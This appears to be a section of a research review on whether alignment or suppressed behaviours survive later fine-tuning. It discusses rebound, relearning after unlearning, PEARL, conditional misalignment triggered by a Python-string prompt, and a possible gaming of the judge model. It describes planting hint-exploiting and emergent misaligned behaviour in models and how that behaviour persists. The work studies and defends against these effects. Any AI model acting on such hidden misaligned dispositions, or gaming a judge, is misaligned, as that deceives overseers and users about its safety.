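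Going back gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from large (0.227 against 0.323) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). But a later copy has already been trained on more of the dataset, so it may have a lower loss on any text in that style. Earlier copies may also write more predictable answers, which measuring a separate model's loss on both sets of answers would help rule out.

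Rebound means that a model with more alignment training loses the effects faster when it is later trained the opposite way. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 and Gemma models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. The models with more positive training started with higher scores but ended with lower ones than the models with less. Their scores fell quickly and then levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama versions with more pretraining.

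A pull towards pretraining is only one possible explanation for this pattern. A model trained on 10,000 favourable reviews has also learned how film reviews continue, so later training on negative reviews may need to change only the sentiment. Those negative reviews also taught the opposite behaviour directly, so neutral data would be a cleaner test for a pull. Ji and colleagues again found a rebound when they reversed the order, training on negative examples first and positive ones second. A pull towards the pretraining distribution from either direction might explain this, but so might the latest training being easy to overturn.

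Results from other experiments are mixed. Tice and colleagues' models didn't generally return to their old rates of misaligned choices after further training on unrelated data, which is evidence against a strong tendency for suppressed behaviours to return.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found some of the predicted movement back toward the pretrained model. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen chat models on ordinary instructions, selecting examples by gradient size. Training on large-gradient examples left the models' output probabilities closer to the pretrained model's than training on moderate-gradient examples did. In Qwen, the KL divergence from the pretrained model was 0.14 with large-gradient examples and 0.18 with moderate ones, while the divergence from the aligned model was 0.25 and 0.17 respectively. The models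 trained on moderate-gradient examples also kept more of their safety.

Bach and colleagues call this preliminary support for elasticity. Many of the large-gradient examples were requests for very short answers, which chat models rarely give, so part of the movement may be a change of style.

### A rebound without a pull from pretraining

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a rebound that doesn't depend on the size of the pretraining data. Supervised training raises the score of each word in the training text and lowers the scores of the alternatives, most of all those the model currently finds most probable. In the simplest case, where training on a word affects only that word's own score, the resulting force on alignment is

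$$F=-a\sum_i p_i^2+(1-a)\sum_j q_j^2$$

Here $a$ is the probability that the model's answer is aligned, $p_i$ is the probability of each possible next word in aligned answers, and $q_j$ is the corresponding probability in other answers. When $F$ is negative, the model moves away from alignment.

Suppose a model gives aligned answers 90% of the time, and these begin with one of two equally likely words, so the squared probabilities of the opening words sum to 0.5 among aligned answers. If the other answers are spread evenly over ten opening words, their sum of squares is 0.1 and $F=-0.9\times0.5+0.1\times0.1=-0.44$. If the aligned answers were also spread evenly over ten words, $F$ would be only −0.08. Refusals that all begin alike should therefore weaken faster than varied ones. The content of the new training text also has an effect, which can strengthen or cancel this one.

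The formula works in both directions, because a strongly misaligned model has a small $a$ and $F$ can push it towards alignment. This could explain why Ji and colleagues found a rebound whichever kind of example came first. The formula is an approximation for small training steps, and it assumes that the way training on one example affects others stays fairly stable.

Huang and colleagues also report that a model learns alignment faster the second time, even after other fine-tuning has weakened the visible behaviour. They found this for safety, emergent misalignment and text sentiment. This is a saving in Ebbinghaus's sense, because it is measured by comparing a model's second learning with its first. Ruling out a general benefit from the fine-tuning in between would also require testing a model that had that fine-tuning but not the original alignment.

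### Identical answers from different weights

The strongest evidence that old weights matter comes from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025). This is a different group from the one that studied toxic neurons in GPT-2. They studied abilities rather than dispositions, but included the comparison that most experiments lack.

In one experiment, a network with 100 million weights learned from a billion tokens each of English and Korean, while a second network of the same design learned only from the English. In another, a network with 300 million weights learned all four arithmetic operations along with English text, while its comparison model learned only addition and subtraction. The researchers call the comparison models oracles because they behave as a perfectly cleaned model should.

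Lee and colleagues then trained two students to imitate each oracle's output probabilities, a process called distillation. One student started from the network that had the unwanted ability, the other from random weights. Both came to match the oracle almost perfectly, including on Korean text or multiplication and division. The researchers then trained the oracle and both students on the missing ability for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates for each network and used the one that gave the fastest relearning.

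The student that once had the ability regained it quickly, while the student that started from random weights was about as slow as the oracle. The paper gives these results as curves rather than as a ratio of steps, but the saving was clearly above 1 for the first student and close to 1 for the second. Since the networks had given nearly the same answers, the difference must have come from the weights. A network can therefore behave as if it had never learned something and still relearn it unusually fast.

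Real developers have no oracle to imitate, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test with three existing methods of unlearning, which train a model to lose a chosen ability. One method trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads unwanted material. In the arithmetic network, this cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.8% to 1.3%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 87.5% to 79.5%. The network still relearned the suppressed ability quickly. When a randomly initialised student was trained to imitate the suppressed network, the student inherited the suppression but relearned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle.

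The result was weaker for an unlearning method that worked on internal activations. In arithmetic, that method had already damaged addition and subtraction and left some of the unwanted ability in place. A student trained to imitate the resulting model's answers also learns whatever unwanted ability those answers still show.

### Damaging the old weights by degrees

Training a new network from random weights is expensive, so the same researchers also tried damaging the old one only partly. They replaced each suppressed weight with

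$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weight to discard, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 0.05 and a noise value of 0.02 give $0.02+0.0012=0.0212$. The damaged network then learned to imitate the suppressed network's answers.

Discarding more of the old weights made relearning slower. In the language network, discarding a fifth made a noticeable difference, while the arithmetic network needed more than half to be discarded. This gradual relationship makes it harder to attribute an old network's faster relearning to an accidental difference between it and a new one. At the strongest setting, the resulting model was as resistant to relearning as one trained from scratch on filtered data, and took 60 to 80% as much computing to produce.

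There is less evidence from larger models. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, using test questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Discarding a quarter of each weight slowed relearning, but it also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 55% to 49%. Discarding 60% lowered accuracy to 25%, the level of guessing. Other methods had a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability in this model. The researchers suspect they did too little repair training, since they used only 300 million tokens, compared with 2 trillion in pretraining.

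Korean and multiplication also differ from a disposition, such as a tendency to refuse or insult. A language requires many stored associations, and learning it from scratch takes a lot of data. A disposition may require much less new learning. If so, even a model that never had it could acquire it quickly, and having had it before would save little training.

### Suppressing planted behaviours

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used rank-32 LoRA adapters to train two kinds of bad behaviour into OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They then suppressed the behaviours in several ways and trained the models further.

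One behaviour had a narrow trigger. The model learned to follow hints planted in multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a professor had named a wrong option as correct. The exploit rate is the share of questions where the model answers correctly without a hint but switches to the hinted wrong option when given one. It rose from 26.1% in the original model to 70.3% after the model learned this behaviour.

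The other behaviour was emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code. It had no obvious trigger, and 29.5% of the model's answers to open questions were misaligned. The researchers could use only general safety data to suppress it, because there was no specific habit to correct.

The training method PEARL builds on the observation that ordinary safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. It collects bad answers from the misbehaving model and cuts them off at random points. During reinforcement learning, the model has to continue these fragments as well as answer normal prompts, and it is rewarded only for the text it adds. The model therefore practises recovering from mistakes it would seldom make once suppression had begun to work.

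The table shows results for GPT-OSS-20B. In the misalignment experiments, GRPO and PEARL began with a short round of supervised training:

| Suppression method | Exploit rate after suppression | After 2,000 more hint examples | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | Misaligned answers after suppression | After 18,000 more insecure-code examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
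| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

PEARL suppressed both behaviours most strongly in this model, and its effect held up best under further training. Supervised training on good endings for the same fragments of bad answers was less effective, leaving an exploit rate of 8.4% that rose to 35.4% after further training on 2,000 hint examples. In a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, however, simple supervised tuning withstood 2,000 hint examples better than PEARL did, perhaps because it targeted the hints directly.

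GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards for reducing misalignment and judged the results, so PEARL might have trained models to score well with that particular judge. This is unlikely to fully explain PEARL's ranking as the most durable method, because three other judges also ranked it first.

After supervised tuning had suppressed the exploit, training on reasoning examples unrelated to hints raised its rate from 5.9% to 11.1%. The original model already followed hints 26.1% of the time, so the increase may be a partial return to that original behaviour rather than to the planted one. The reasoning data did not bring back emergent misalignment, whose rate after supervised suppression fell further, from 3.6% to 0.9%.

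### A saving below one

The misalignment results from He and colleagues include something close to a relearning test, because they also trained the original model on the insecure code. The original model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 1.5% to 13.3% after 2,000 examples. Another model had learned the behaviour and then lost it through supervised tuning. When it was trained on the insecure code again, its rate was 11.4% after 12,000 examples and 14.8% after 18,000. By interpolation, it needed about 15,000 examples to reach 13.3%, which gives a saving of about 0.13 (2,000 divided by 15,000). The PEARL model never came near that rate.

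The suppressed models learned the bad behaviour more slowly than a model that had never had it. But they had also trained on 500 examples of safe answers, which may have protected them whether or not any of the old behaviour remained, so the result doesn't show that suppression erased it. A fairer comparison would give the original model the same 500 examples before exposing it to insecure code. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every suppressed behaviour returns faster than a new one forms.

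### Where corrective training doesn't reach

A behaviour can also seem to have gone because the tests don't include the situations that trigger it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations with helpful, harmless answers. After the full 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a system prompt also asked it to format its answers as a Python string, as if it were writing code, 0.41% were misaligned. The rate was zero for GPT-4o without either round of training.

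The test collected 100 answers to each of eight questions in each of three training runs, so 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400, mostly from two questions. The effect is small, but the researchers found similar results with a different set of corrective examples and with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

The order of training mattered more. Corrective training after the insecure code removed much more of the misaligned behaviour, though not all of it, than mixing the code with ordinary conversations in a single round of training. Models trained on the mixture passed the standard tests much more often than they passed the version with the coding prompt. When insecure code made up one fifth of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under that prompt.

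This is evidence that the behaviour survived rather than returned, since the test changes the prompt and not the weights. Similarly, the network in the previous section stopped insulting users in calm conversations but still insulted them in tense ones. Researchers should therefore test for the behaviour in related contexts before starting a relearning experiment. Otherwise they may mistake a persistent behaviour for one that returned.

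In both this experiment and that of He and colleagues, the researchers planted bad behaviour by fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. A disposition from pretraining develops over trillions of tokens and may be linked to many other abilities, which could make it harder to remove. Emergent misalignment may be an intermediate case, because fine-tuning on insecure code seems to draw on a malicious persona that the model already had. These experiments provide only indirect evidence about what alignment training does to a base model's own tendencies.

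### Decisions that resist change

Trained behaviour can also be hard to shift. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) asked Llama 3.1 and Mistral chat models to decide whether to remove or allow posts containing medical claims or possible hate speech. They recorded each model's decisions without a policy, then supplied a stricter or more permissive policy and counted how many of the decisions that conflicted with it changed.

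The stricter policy on medical claims changed only 10.2% of Llama's decisions to allow a post, while the more permissive policy changed 69.4% of its decisions to remove a post. Fine-tuning with LoRA on examples of the stricter medical policy raised the share of changed "allow" decisions to 45.2%. For the stricter hate-speech policy, LoRA seemed to make the models less likely to change their decisions. The share they changed fell from 48.0% to 21.3% in Llama and from 58.1% to 11.6% in Mistral.

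The measure probably overstates the resistance. For the stricter policies, it includes every post the model had allowed, even if the new policy would allow it too. In the Llama hate-speech experiment, the dataset labels most of these posts neither hateful nor offensive. A ban on offensive content gives no reason to remove them, so a model that kept allowing them may have learned the policy correctly. LoRA changed 75 to 80% of the decisions on the posts labelled offensive or hateful, although there were fewer than 30 of them.

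Some decisions resisted both instructions and fine-tuning. But the experiment used only finished chat models, so it can't show whether alignment training or pretraining caused that resistance. Barreto and colleagues also point out that full fine-tuning might still change decisions that resisted LoRA.

### Does alignment last longer with LoRA or full fine-tuning?

None of these experiments directly compares how well suppression lasts after LoRA and after full fine-tuning. He et al. used LoRA both to plant and to suppress behaviour in GPT-OSS-20B, while Huang et al. used full fine-tuning. Guo et al. compared the two methods for the later training that weakened refusals, but not for the safety training itself. Shuttleworth et al. found that RoBERTa lost earlier skills faster with a series of merged LoRA adapters than with full fine-tuning, but each model learned the old and new skills by the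 same method, so the effects of the two stages can't be separated.

To compare LoRA and full fine-tuning directly, researchers would give two copies of the same base model the same safety training, one by each method, until both refused equally often. They would merge the LoRA adapter into the model's weights so that it couldn't simply be switched off. They would then train both models on the same unrelated data by the same method and count the steps until each model's refusals fell to a chosen level.

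A rank-1 update changes each matrix along a single direction, so later training might cancel it with one small change and bring the suppressed behaviour back. But unrelated training might rarely disturb that direction, in which case the rank-1 update would outlast a large one spread over many directions.
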